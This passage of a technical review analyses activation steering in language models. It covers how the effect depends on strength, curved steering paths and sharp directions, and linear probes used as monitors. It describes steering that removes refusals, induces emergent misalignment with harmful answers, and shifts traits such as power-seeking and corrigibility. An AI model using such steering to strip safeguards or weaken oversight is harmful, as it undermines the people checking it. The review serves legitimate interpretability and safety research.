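Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the target concept's total probability always rises with steering strength α and follows a tanh curve. This is a rescaled sigmoid, since tanh(x/2) = 2 · sigmoid(x) − 1. Any probability can be written as a rescaled tanh of half its log-odds, so the tanh shape is uninformative without knowing how the log-odds depend on α. In this model, the log-odds always rise with α, but not necessarily linearly. They would rise linearly, as in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, if all words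 in the concept had one value of M and all other words had another.

The theory also gives the cost of gentle steering. Cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text, increases by approximately

½ · (average variance of M) · α²

for small α. There is no term proportional to α because a perfectly trained model already sits at the minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero. A tenth of the strength therefore costs a hundredth as much, while the log-odds of the target concept still rise by about a tenth as much. This is a good argument for weak steering, and it rests directly on smoothness. An imperfectly trained model could also have a small linear term, which would make steering slightly helpful in one direction.

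The researchers then steered eleven real language models towards twelve concepts, including evil, joy and mathematics. The probabilities of most words related to the concept rose and fell as predicted, while a few kept rising. On a million tokens of web text, cross-entropy was lowest at or near zero steering strength and curved upwards on both sides. Another language model judged whether generated answers showed the concept, and its ratings mostly followed a sigmoid curve as steering strength increased. The ratings departed from that curve in some cases where punctuation marks became the most likely next token and the text degenerated.

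### Extreme strengths erase the prompt

Unlike the simplified model, real transformers normalise the activation before each layer reads it, so what the layer writes has a limited size however large α becomes. The term αv in the residual stream has no such limit until the end of the model. There, a last normalisation divides the total by its own size. As α grows, everything except v shrinks towards nothing, and the scores approach

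W · normalise(v)

where W is the matrix that turns the final activation into word scores. The prompt no longer appears in the formula. Once αv is ten times as long as the rest of the stream put together, the final activation points within about 6 degrees of v, whatever the user asked.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved this limit for vectors added at every token position. It explains why cross-entropy stops rising at very large strengths in their measurements, since stronger steering can't reduce the model's use of its input once the model ignores it entirely. It could also explain the drift to 50 percent in the persona experiments. If the model gives the same answer to every question, and the persona would say yes to half of them, the model matches the persona half the time. The limit doesn't predict the strength at which these effects begin.

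Xu and colleagues measured how steering strength affects a model's preference for a concept and its ability to give sensible answers. They compared the probabilities of matched pairs of answers, one showing the target concept and the other its opposite. The ratio of the two probabilities gives the model's preference. Their sum, which they call utility, indicates whether the model still gives sensible answers. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, the log-odds of preference rose in a straight line at small strengths, then bent and levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as steering got stronger in either direction.

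They explain the decline by a loss of validity as the activation leaves the region of natural activations. Their formula for preference is

log-odds = (aα + β) · D(α) + b

where D is close to 1 near natural activations and falls towards 0 further away. It fits the measurements well, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. However, the curve has nine adjustable constants when both steering directions are counted, and the normalisation argument also predicts that the response levels off. The good fit therefore describes the breakdown better than it explains it.

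### Steering from one basin to another

The log-odds formulas treat the rest of the network as nearly linear. Finlayson and colleagues instead base their explanation on the plateaus, which they call basins, and propose that steering works when it moves an activation from one basin to another. On this account, steering fails if the push is too weak, because later layers pull the activation back, or too strong, because the activation overshoots the target basin.

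They looked for such basins along the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct. At many token positions of a response, they found two, one containing activations from refusals and the other containing activations from helpful answers. They then asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token position of its response, far enough to reach the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations at later positions fell into the refusal basin without further steering.

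Strong steering at one position was enough to cause a refusal, which is notable because experimenters usually steer refusal weakly at every position. But the continued refusal at later positions is weak evidence for basins, because a model that has begun to refuse will normally continue, since its earlier words are part of its input. The demonstration also covers only one question, a harmless one.

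A larger experiment measured how well steering makes Llama 3.1 8B switch from English to Chinese. The steering vector was the difference between the average activations for Chinese and English Wikipedia articles at layer 16. The researchers compared four ways of choosing the strength:

- Untuned steering uses the difference vector as it is, with α = 1.
- Tuned steering uses the single strength that worked best on 1,000 other activations from English Wikipedia.
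- Adaptive steering finds, for each activation, the low point of the neighbouring basin in the steering direction and chooses the strength that lands there.
- The oracle tries different strengths on each test activation and keeps the best one, which gives an upper limit for the other methods.

They tested each method on 10,000 tokens of English Wikipedia, and on another 10,000 from general web text to see how well it worked on unfamiliar text. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese and how often it was non-Chinese. The rest were punctuation and other tokens that belong to no particular language.

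| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, web text | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.2% | 18.7% | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Tuned | 11.2% | 8.2% | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Adaptive | 10.6% | 6.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Oracle | 4.4% | 3.9% | 79.1% | 82.4% |

On Wikipedia, tuning one strength for all activations lowers the failure rate by 6 percentage points, and adapting the strength to each activation lowers it by only another 0.6. On web text, adapting the strength lowers the rate by 1.6 points, which is 19 percent of the failures that remain after tuning. Finlayson and colleagues found all these differences statistically significant. The basin method therefore seems most useful where the tuning data don't match the text being steered.

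The oracle, which gives each activation its own best strength, eliminates more than half of the failures that occur under the tuned fixed strength. Adaptive steering achieves about a tenth of this reduction on Wikipedia and a little over a third on web text. So the best strength varies a lot between activations, but the position of the neighbouring basin accounts for only part of the variation.

Finlayson and colleagues call their method parameter-free, but it uses a maximum strength and falls back on the tuned strength when it finds no basin. The fallback was used in less than 0.5 percent of cases. The test covers only the next token, and a Chinese character counts as a success even if it makes no sense in the sentence.

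### Coherence collapse and the strengths between two tests

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) show in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* that behaviour can respond so nonlinearly to steering strength that interpolating between two tested strengths fails badly. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure computer code. Fine-tuning on such code is known to make models harmful in unrelated areas too. They then used the average difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations as a steering vector, adding it to the original model at each of its first 16 layers.

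The steered model answered 313 harmful requests at each of five strengths. A second language model scored every answer for harmfulness and coherence. An answer counted as coherent if its coherence score was above 50 out of 100.

| Strength | Coherent answers | Answers both coherent and harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 of 313 | 1 (0.3%) |
| 2 | – | 27 (8.6%) |
| 2.5 | – | 117 (37.4%) |
| 3 | 63 of 313 | 40 (12.8%) |
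| 5 | 4 of 313 | 0 |

A safety test at strengths 1 and 5 alone would have found one harmful answer in 626. Linear interpolation between them would predict that about 0.2 percent of answers are harmful at strength 2.5, but the true figure is 37 percent. At strength 3, 40 of the model's 63 coherent answers were harmful, so the fall at higher strengths doesn't mean that the model became safe again. At strength 5, it mostly produced near-empty or repetitive output. Cao and colleagues caution that five strengths are too few to establish a phase transition, and the decline could be steep but continuous.

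*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) reports a similar reversal. Steering OLMo-2-7B to refuse while it worked as an agent (a model that uses tools over several turns) had almost the full effect at strength 30 and none at 43. A standard dose-response curve fitted to these data put the half-effect strength at 37, in the middle of this drop. Pinto therefore excluded the case from the main results.

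The response can take other shapes as well. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered five traits in Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. The model worked through 50 agent scenarios per setting, in which it could search the web, run code, handle files or ask the user for help. Yap found three kinds of response:

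- An inverted U, for autonomy and deference. At strength 2, the autonomy vector raised the number of actions the model took without asking from 0.3 to 2.1 per scenario. Above strength 5, the model made no tool calls at all. For deference, the same collapse came at strength 3 when Yap steered every token position.
- An abrupt switch, for eagerness to use tools. At strength 2, the model made no tool call in 58 percent of scenarios, compared with 38 percent without steering. At strength 3, it made 4.3 calls per scenario, up from 1.3 without steering, and 88 percent of them were web searches.
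- Pure suppression, for persistence and risk-taking. Stronger steering made the model ask for help less often but didn't make it do anything else instead.

The dip before the abrupt switch is 29 scenarios instead of 19, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in 20. The jump to over four calls is much more convincing. Some of the abruptness could also be a discontinuity, if steering changes which of the model's experts run.

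Yap derived the vectors from linear probes, but how well a probe fitted its trait didn't predict which shape its vector would produce. The probes for risk-taking and tool use fitted about equally well at the same layer, with R² of 0.795 and 0.792, yet one vector only suppressed behaviour while the other changed it. Vector length and layer depth didn't predict the shape either.

Bigelow and colleagues used interpolation to predict the effect of untested strengths very accurately, but they had many tested strengths on both sides, a yes-or-no measure of behaviour, and a known range in which the rule holds. With two or three tests and no separate check on coherence, an experimenter can't tell a safe strength from one at which the model has stopped making sense. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend first finding the largest strength before the output degenerates, then searching below it for the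 strength that has the greatest effect while keeping cross-entropy within a set limit.

### No single strength for every model and setting

Models also break down at different steering strengths. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) used the same 100 pairs of answers to build steering vectors in four models for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users against the evidence. They rescaled each vector to length 1 and added it around layer 20. Mistral 7B broke down at strengths of 6 or more in either direction and Llama 3.1 8B at 20 or more, while Qwen2.5 7B and Phi-3.5 Mini remained usable up to about 28.

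Part of this difference may be a matter of units, since a push of length 6 is larger relative to a model's activations when those activations are short. Dividing the strength by the typical activation length would remove this effect, but not the whole difference. In Yap's experiments, the model stayed coherent in 74 percent of scenarios when the tool-use vector pushed it by 12.8 times the typical size of the activation. The deference vector caused a total collapse at the same strength setting. It was more than twice as long as the autonomy vector, which the model tolerated.

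Even with the same model and vector, the right strength depends on the task. Pinto steered models to refuse or to stop refusing, both in chat and as agents, and compared the strengths at which half of the effect appears. For Qwen2.5-7B steered to refuse, the half-effect strength was 33 in chat and 21 as an agent. For Gemma-3-12B it fell from 2,320 to 1,434, and for Qwen2.5-3B it hardly changed. For Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 4.8 to 5.9, though the rise is not statistically clear in a stricter analysis. A strength calibrated in chat can therefore be much too high for an agent.

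Comparing effects at only one strength can also mislead readers about how well steering carries over from chat to an agent. In Llama, the effect on the agent ranged from 7 to 111 percent of the effect in chat, depending on the strength at which Pinto compared them. In all five combinations of model and steering direction that Pinto could score this way, the effect was weaker in the agent than in chat at some strengths and stronger at others.

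### Predicting the strength a feature needs

Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, found that experimenters can partly estimate the necessary steering strength in advance from how crowded the feature directions are, which would reduce trial and error. They steered with individual sparse autoencoder latents that were more active on harmful requests than on neutral text. For each latent, they recorded the smallest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points on 100 prompts. They measured crowding as the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbours, which can be computed without running the model.

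Latents in crowded surroundings needed less steering strength. This relationship was strongest in the middle of Gemma-2-9B, where the rank correlation between crowding and the strength needed was −0.55. A simple classifier based on crowding and two related measures separated easy latents from hard ones with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.82, depending on the model and layer.

The likely reason is helpful interference between latents. Pushing along one latent's direction also raises the readings of its neighbours, and if they also promote refusal, their contributions add up. In the Gemma-2-9B experiment, the neighbours of easy latents were 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard ones.

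Crowding also predicted the strength needed somewhat better than the effect of a small test push did. In a version of the experiment on Gemma-2-2B, the strength needed had a rank correlation of −0.44 with crowding and −0.34 with the change in refusal rate at strength 1. With only 89 latents, this difference could be due to chance. But the first-order approximation assumes that the response to a small push determines the response to a large one, and here the response to a small push only modestly predicted the strength needed.

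The method can rank latents by the steering strength they need, but it can't predict the strength itself. A regression on crowding explained almost none of the variation in the actual strengths, partly because Khan and colleagues tested only eight positive strengths and most latents needed 2, 3 or 5. Crowding predicted the ranking less well in Llama-3.1-8B, and not at all in the deepest layer they tested in Gemma-2-2B. In Qwen3-8B, crowding didn't predict the ranking among latents that responded, and latents that never reached the threshold tended to be more crowded, the reverse of the pattern elsewhere.

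All of these results concern refusal, and they rely on a keyword search that missed about 40 percent of refusals. Khan and colleagues leave open whether crowded latents have worse side effects. This seems likely, since steering that affects many neighbouring latents will also affect some unrelated to the intended behaviour.

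## What a straight steering path passes through

Steering strength sets how far an activation moves, but the effect also depends on the direction of the move and the regions it passes through. Standard steering assumes that moving in a straight line is safe and that equal steps in different directions disturb the model about equally. Several teams tested these assumptions in 2026 and built steering methods that drop one of them.

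### A curve through activations and a curve through outputs

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions whose answers have a natural order, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" The answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages from 10 to 100. For each question, they recorded the last token's activation at layer 28 of 32 and the model's probability for every possible answer, counting all unrelated words as one extra option.

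They first reduced the activations to the 64 dimensions in which they vary most. Then they averaged the activations that share a correct answer and drew a cubic spline, a smooth curve, exactly through the averages in order. For weekdays and months, the curve closes into a loop. They fitted a second curve to the outputs in the same way, using the square root of each probability, because the straight distance between these square roots gives the Hellinger distance,

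d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2

which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities that don't overlap at all.

Answers that are far apart along the activation curve are also far apart along the output curve. The straight distance between two activations is a poorer guide to the distance along the output curve, especially for ages:

| Answers | Correlation using distance along the activation curve | Correlation using straight distance between activations |
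|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

Part of this agreement is automatic, so the steering experiments are better evidence. Both curves pass through the answers in the same order, so both distances grow with every answer. With 91 ages, the two distances would correlate strongly even if the individual steps varied a lot in length. The straight-line column also compares a straight distance with one measured along a curve.

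The researchers moved the activation from the average for one answer to the average for another in 50 steps, either along the spline or in a straight line, and averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. Along the spline, the probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and the researchers call these jumps teleportation. Near the line's midpoint, unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

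They also measured how far each output lay from the nearest point on the output curve, using −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero for identical probabilities. Summed over the 50 steps, this distance was on average 2.8 times smaller along the spline than along the straight path. For weekdays it was 0.34 against 0.93, and for ages 5.21 against 13.49. The straight path averaged only 0.02 per step for weekdays, so most of its outputs there must have been close to natural ones. For ages it averaged 0.27, which is a substantial departure.

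A made-up example shows that a straight path can fail even if the rest of the network is linear. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, each day's score is 10 times the activation's projection onto that day's direction, and all unrelated words together have a fixed score of 4. At Monday's point, softmax gives Monday 95 percent. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the activation is near the centre, so every day's score is low and unrelated words get 74 percent. Halfway along the arc, Tuesday and Wednesday get almost 50 percent each, and unrelated words get 0.3 percent. Jumps can arise similarly in more dimensions. If each age had its own perpendicular direction, a straight line from 36 to 91 would not raise the score of any age in between.

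Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose a path along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring those activations to lie on the activation curve. The resulting paths followed the spline fairly well for weekdays, months and letters, with R² between 0.75 and 0.78, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. The fit was weaker for ages, with R² of 0.47, compared with 0.24 for straight lines.

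The results extend to two-dimensional surfaces. When the model had learned from its prompt that arbitrary words occupied a 5 × 5 grid, steering along one axis of the fitted surface changed the position along that axis and left the other nearly unchanged. In a small video model of a car in a valley, straight distance between activations had almost no relation to distance along the output curve (correlation 0.06), because the activation curve folds back on itself. Steering halfway along a straight path produced an image of a blurred car.

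### How much of the gain comes from the curve

The spline runs through each answer's average activation, so steering along it must pass through every intermediate answer. The result would look just as orderly if the answers sat on separate plateaus with gaps between them, as Gupta and colleagues found for weekdays. A path through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday would cross one plateau and then the other, and averaging over 16 prompts would blur any abrupt switches. The experiment is good evidence that steering works better when it passes close to natural activations, but it doesn't show that those activations form a continuous surface.

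The comparison also changed two things at once. Steering along the spline replaced only the 64 fitted dimensions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation, whereas straight steering replaced the entire activation. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, repeated the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and confined both methods to 64 dimensions. The difference in how natural the outputs were almost disappeared. The table gives the departure from natural outputs, where lower is better:

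| Path | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 64 dimensions | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| Spline, 64 dimensions | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| Learned path, all 4,096 dimensions | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |

The near-tie is only weak evidence that the shape of the path is unimportant, because neither method steered strongly. At the end of the path, the target was the most likely word for only 29 percent of weekday pairs. For months and ages, the target was always the most likely word, but its average probability was just 13 or 14 percent. Still, much of the 2.8-fold gain may come from which dimensions the researchers replaced.

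To learn a path, Oozeer and colleagues trained a small network to encode activations so that the distance between two codes matches the Hellinger distance between the outputs. Steering then follows the shortest path by that measure. The method needs a list of possible answers, but not their order or labels for individual prompts. It reached the target at least as reliably on every task, and its outputs were far more natural for weekdays and months but less natural for letters and ages. Because the method also replaces the whole activation, it still needs to be compared with a straight line in all 4,096 dimensions under the same conditions, which Oozeer and colleagues list as a next step.

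All of these tasks have a tidy structure, and the answer is the next word. Wurgaft and colleagues write that nobody has yet shown whether traits such as refusal or sycophancy have a geometry that researchers could fit this way.

### Curved paths for traits without an order

Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, applied curved steering to traits of this less orderly kind, including power-seeking and rudeness. They first tried to measure how curved the activations are. They trained several autoencoders, networks that compress an activation into a short code and then reconstruct it, and treated the set of possible reconstructions as the activation surface. For 500 random pairs of activations per trait, they computed a distortion ratio,

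R = (length of the shortest path along the surface) / (straight distance between the codes)

Many ratios were well above 1, and they differed between traits. Raval and colleagues conclude that activation space isn't flat.

This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The path length is measured in activation space and the straight distance in code space, so even a flat surface has a ratio of 3 if the decoder stretches codes threefold. If the decoder stretches some directions more than others, the ratio also varies between pairs on a flat surface. The decoder is also continuous, so it produces one connected surface even when the data form separate clusters. A ratio above 1 may therefore reflect curvature, scaling or gaps in the data.

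The steering method doesn't depend on this ratio. It uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main directions of variation after adding products of coordinates to each activation. For a kernel of degree 2,

k(x, y) = (x·y + γ)²

gives the same result as listing the coordinates and all their pairwise products in one long vector and taking an ordinary dot product. Raval and colleagues keep 20 dimensions of this larger space, take a straight step there from the average without the trait towards the average with it, and convert the result back into an activation. They then add back whatever part of the original activation the 20 dimensions missed. A straight step in the larger space usually becomes a curved one in activation space, and its length and direction depend on where it starts.

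On artificial data from spheres, the method was about as good as straight steering when the curvature was low and stayed much closer to the surface when it was high. The results for language models are mixed. The choice tasks show the change in the probability of the trait-matching option, in percentage points, and the open-ended tasks show the change in another model's rating out of 100:

| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball |
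|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness (choice) | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Wealth-seeking (choice) | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| Power-seeking (choice) | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Corrigibility (choice) | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Humour (open-ended) | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
| Rudeness (open-ended) | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement (open-ended) | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness (open-ended) | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

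Curveball wins ten of the sixteen comparisons, loses five and ties one. It wins seven of the eight choice tasks but only three of the eight open-ended ones, and its loss on rudeness in Llama is larger than any of its gains in that model.

Measurements by Raval and colleagues suggest that much of their method's benefit comes from fitting the size of the step to each activation, rather than from curvature. They tested whether the method moved an activation further when its counterpart with the trait was further away. In Llama, it did so for self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, the three choice tasks it won, with rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54. The correlation was −0.42 for corrigibility, which it lost, and close to zero for the open-ended traits. Finlayson and colleagues had already found that the best steering strength varies a lot between activations, and adjusting it doesn't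 require a curved path.

The steering direction also varies. When Raval and colleagues grouped the Llama activations without corrigibility into clusters and computed a steering vector for each, the vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the overall average. A single vector is therefore a compromise between clusters, whether each cluster is flat or curved.

### Directions in which the output changes fastest

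A steering vector can also fail because part of it points in a direction that the later layers amplify strongly. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) propose that this explains anti-steering, where a vector moves behaviour the wrong way on some inputs. They cite earlier work that found anti-steering on 30 to 50 percent of inputs.

They choose one word that signals the intended behaviour, such as "Great" for positive sentiment, and measure the steering loss as

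L(v) = average over prompts of −log P(word | h + αv)

The steering Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L with respect to the steering vector v. It describes the curvature of L for small changes in v. The sharp directions are the 15 eigenvectors of H whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. Estimating them from 12 prompts takes about 40 seconds per layer.

Their first proposition splits the Hessian into two terms:

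H = α² · average over prompts of [ Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σⱼ (∂ℓ/∂zⱼ) ∇²zⱼ ]

Here z is the list of word scores, J their Jacobian with respect to the steered activation, p the next-word probabilities and ℓ the loss on one prompt. For a small push u, the first term gives the variance of the score changes Ju, weighting each word by its probability. It is large when the push changes the scores of likely words relative to one another. The second term measures the curvature of the later layers and is zero if they are linear.

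Azizi and colleagues write that the first term usually dominates. If so, a sharp direction is mainly one to which the next word is very sensitive, and it could exist even in a network whose scores respond linearly. They also infer that the effects of sharp directions vary erratically between inputs. The proposition doesn't establish this, because the first term is the same for u and −u, so it gives no information about which way behaviour will move.

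The second proposition concerns removing the sharp part of a steering vector. Let P project onto the sharp directions and let ε = ‖Pv‖²/‖v‖² be the share of v's squared length that lies in them. The cleaned vector v − Pv then has these properties:

- Its cosine similarity with v is √(1 − ε), and its length is √(1 − ε) times that of v.
- The loss changes by at most ‖Pg‖√ε‖v‖ + ½|λ₁|ε‖v‖², plus smaller terms, where g is the gradient and λ₁ the largest eigenvalue.
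- The curvature along the cleaned vector is at most |λ₁₆|, the largest eigenvalue that remains.

In the experiments, ε, the share of the steering vector's squared length that lies in the sharp directions, was between 1 and 5 percent. Removing that part left a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to the original. At 5 percent, however, the removed part is 22 percent as long as the original vector. Fifteen random directions would capture only about 0.4 percent of the squared length, so steering vectors point into the sharp directions more than chance would predict.

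Azizi and colleagues report that removal reduces curvature by a factor of |λ₁|/|λ₁₆|, which had a median of 4 and a maximum of about 12. This factor compares upper bounds on curvature for the worst possible vectors. A vector with ε = 0.05 already has a curvature of at most 0.05|λ₁| + 0.95|λ₁₆|. At the median ratio, this bound is 1.15|λ₁₆|, and removal lowers it only to |λ₁₆|. The actual curvature might fall by much more, but the proposition doesn't guarantee it.

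The bound on the loss comes from a second-order approximation around a vector applied at strength 1, but the text-generation tests used strengths of 3 and 5. At strength 5, the removed part of the push can be longer than the original vector. Azizi and colleagues note that their bounds don't cover this range. They also treat the ratio of eigenvalues as independent of strength because α² multiplies the whole Hessian, but J and p also change as the activation moves further.

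### What the sharp directions do to behaviour

The experiments covered three layers each of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with four target behaviours: positive sentiment, honest disagreement, respectful language and refusal of harmful requests. In these 36 conditions, the ratio of the largest to the smallest estimated eigenvalue ranged from 50 to 3,727. The exact figures depend on the estimation method. In one condition, quadrupling the number of search steps raised the ratio from 766 to 1,488. But even a ratio of 50 means that some directions have much larger effects than others.

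When Azizi and colleagues steered with the sharp part alone, the model preferred the opposite word on 53 to 100 percent of inputs, depending on the condition. They count all 36 conditions as reversed behaviour. This overstates the result, because the rates include inputs on which the model already preferred the opposite word before steering. Random directions also produced rates of 60 to 86 percent in most conditions. Rates near 100 percent, as for refusal in Llama, are convincing, but a rate of 53 percent could mean that steering had no effect.

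They also rescaled the sharp part before testing it. If they scaled it up to the length of the full vector, as they did for the flattest part, it pushed the model 4.5 to 10 times further in the sharp directions than ordinary steering does. Some of the damage could then come from steering too strongly.

The results for cleaned vectors are more useful in practice. In generated text, cleaned vectors beat the originals in all 25 conditions tested, across sentiment, honesty and refusal. At one layer of Mistral, the sentiment score rose from 0.67 to 0.97. The original refusal vectors lowered Qwen's refusal rate from 78 percent to between 36 and 44 percent, while the cleaned ones raised it to between 88 and 98 percent. Reversing the original vector's sign helped less than cleaning it. On honesty, the gain came mostly from doing less harm, because the original vectors had made the models less honest.

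Each comparison used a single steering strength, so cleaning may help partly by weakening steering that was too strong. In Llama, the original vector changed the next-word probabilities by a KL divergence of about 19, which is very large, and cleaning cut that to between a third and a quarter of its size. A lower strength might also have helped the original vector. In a separate comparison at the same layer of Qwen, the original vector already produced 92 percent refusals, and the cleaned one produced 100 percent. Sharp removal seems worth trying, but it is unclear whether it beats the original vector at a well-tuned strength.

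### Giving directions different costs

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) also rejects the assumption that equal-sized changes do equal damage in every direction, but it measures the damage from the activations instead of the output. Its method, COAST, keeps the activation's length fixed and requires a chosen cosine similarity c with the target direction d. Many activations satisfy both conditions, and COAST looks for the one that disturbs other features least.

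If f is the direction of another feature, moving a unit-length activation from h to x changes its reading by f·(x − h). The average squared change over all such features is

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h), where Σ = average of f fᵀ

COAST minimises this quantity subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = c. Since nobody has a complete list of features, Nguyen and colleagues replace Σ with the average of h hᵀ over ordinary activations, which penalises movement more in directions where activations are usually large. If Σ penalises every direction equally, the best solution is to rotate h straight towards d. Otherwise, the activation can reach the same similarity with a smaller penalty by also turning sideways. COAST doesn't assume equal penalties, but it still treats features as fixed directions and uses the same Σ wherever the activation starts.

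COAST improved only slightly on plain rotation. Averaged over steering strengths, the two methods' accuracy on six benchmarks differed by at most about 0.3 percentage points in each of four models, with COAST ahead in two. COAST's steering success was slightly higher in three models and slightly lower in the fourth. Both methods preserve the activation's length, which may explain most of COAST's large advantage over ordinary vector addition.

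Nguyen and colleagues also found that estimated damage correlated negatively with accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B, more strongly than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. They varied the steering method and strength, and stronger steering increases the estimated damage and usually lowers accuracy. Plain distance might correlate nearly as well, so the result doesn't show that Σ has the right weights.

COAST probably doesn't protect the same directions that Azizi and colleagues remove. Azizi and colleagues compared the 15 directions of greatest variance with the 15 sharp directions in one condition, and the two sets overlapped about as little as random sets would. A direction can vary a lot in ordinary text and have little effect on the next word, so a penalty based on variance can miss the most sensitive directions.

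### Whether sensitive directions are noise or features

Azizi and colleagues call the sharp directions noise, but research on error correction suggests that high sensitivity is a sign of a feature. MELBO, an unsupervised search method, is designed to find sensitive directions.

The conflict is sharpest between Azizi and colleagues and Oozeer and colleagues, because the two teams use nearly the same matrix. Oozeer and colleagues say that a good measure of distance should ignore directions that leave the output unchanged and give weight to those that change it. With F for the map from an activation to the square roots of the output probabilities, their ideal measure is J_FᵀJ_F plus a small constant in every direction. Differentiating √p gives

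J_FᵀJ_F = ¼ Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

which is a quarter of the first term in the steering Hessian for a single prompt. (The match is exact only if F lists every word separately, whereas Oozeer and colleagues combine the unrelated ones.) For weekdays, they computed this measure directly, and the resulting paths were almost identical to those from their learned encoder. The same kind of sensitivity therefore guides steering in one method and marks what to remove in the other.

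Differences in layer probably explain little of this. Azizi and colleagues worked at later layers (7 to 24), but the error-correction result also held when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim changed layers.

The difference in distance matters more, because the steering Hessian describes small changes around one steered activation, whereas a plateau experiment pushes the activation until the output changes substantially. The Hessian is also a quadratic measure, equivalent to p = 2 in the error-correction work, and such a measure can be larger along a blend of features than along any single feature. Suppose the output depends equally on two feature directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5. The quadratic response to a unit push is 1.25 along either feature but 1.5 along their even blend, so the blend is the sharpest direction. If only one of the two features promotes the intended behaviour,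 steering along the blend gives mixed results.

The choice of target probably matters most. The Hessian's first term doesn't depend on the intended word, so the sharp directions are those that most affect the next word, whatever it is. In the weekday task the next word is the answer, so an experimenter wants directions that affect it. Honesty or refusal shows over a whole response, while the first word may depend more on format or phrasing. Azizi and colleagues suggest that the sharp directions capture such surface properties. These properties can affect the model's output without being useful for making it honest.

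This explanation fits the evidence but needs a direct test. Researchers could compute the Hessian from the probability of whole responses instead of single words and see whether the same directions are still sharp. They could also measure how far activations must be pushed along each sharp direction to leave a plateau, then repeat the measurement for mixtures of two sharp directions. If the sharp directions are individual features, a mixture should need a larger push than either direction alone, as mixtures of contrastive directions do.

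## What linear probes assume and where they fail

A linear probe reads an activation without changing it, so plateaus and sharp boundaries in later layers can't distort its score. They can still make the score a poor guide to the model's behaviour. The probe also works only if the two classes are suitably placed in activation space.

### Training a probe and trusting it

Alain and Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), as a way to study what each layer of a network contributes. In the usual version, the probe turns an activation h into a probability that it belongs to the positive class, such as "deceptive":

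p = sigmoid(w·h + c)

Training picks the weights w and the constant c that minimise the cross-entropy over n labelled examples, usually with a penalty on large weights:

loss = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ] + λ‖w‖²

Here y is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A monitor raises an alarm when p exceeds a chosen threshold.

People who rely on a probe may be making any of three claims:

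- One flat boundary separates the two classes, in new data as well as in the training data.
- The score grows with the concept, so a higher score means more of it.
- The probe's boundary lies where the model's own behaviour changes.

The usual way of training and testing a probe checks only the claim about separation. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) gives the standard reasoning that a linear probe can succeed only if the classes are linearly separable. Only accuracy on new examples is evidence of such separability. Separating the training data proves little, because in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 4,097 points, however they are labelled.

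### How much accuracy curvature can cost

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, worked out how well a linear probe can possibly do on flat and curved surfaces. Their probes look for social attributes, for instance whether a sentence is about a man or a woman. In the flat case, the activations of each class form a bell-shaped cloud with the same covariance Σ, and the centres of the clouds differ by Δ. The separation s is the Mahalanobis distance between the centres:

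s² = Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ

They score probes by AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The difference between two such scores also follows a bell curve, and AUROC is the share of that curve above zero. The best direction is w = Σ⁻¹Δ, which gives

best AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

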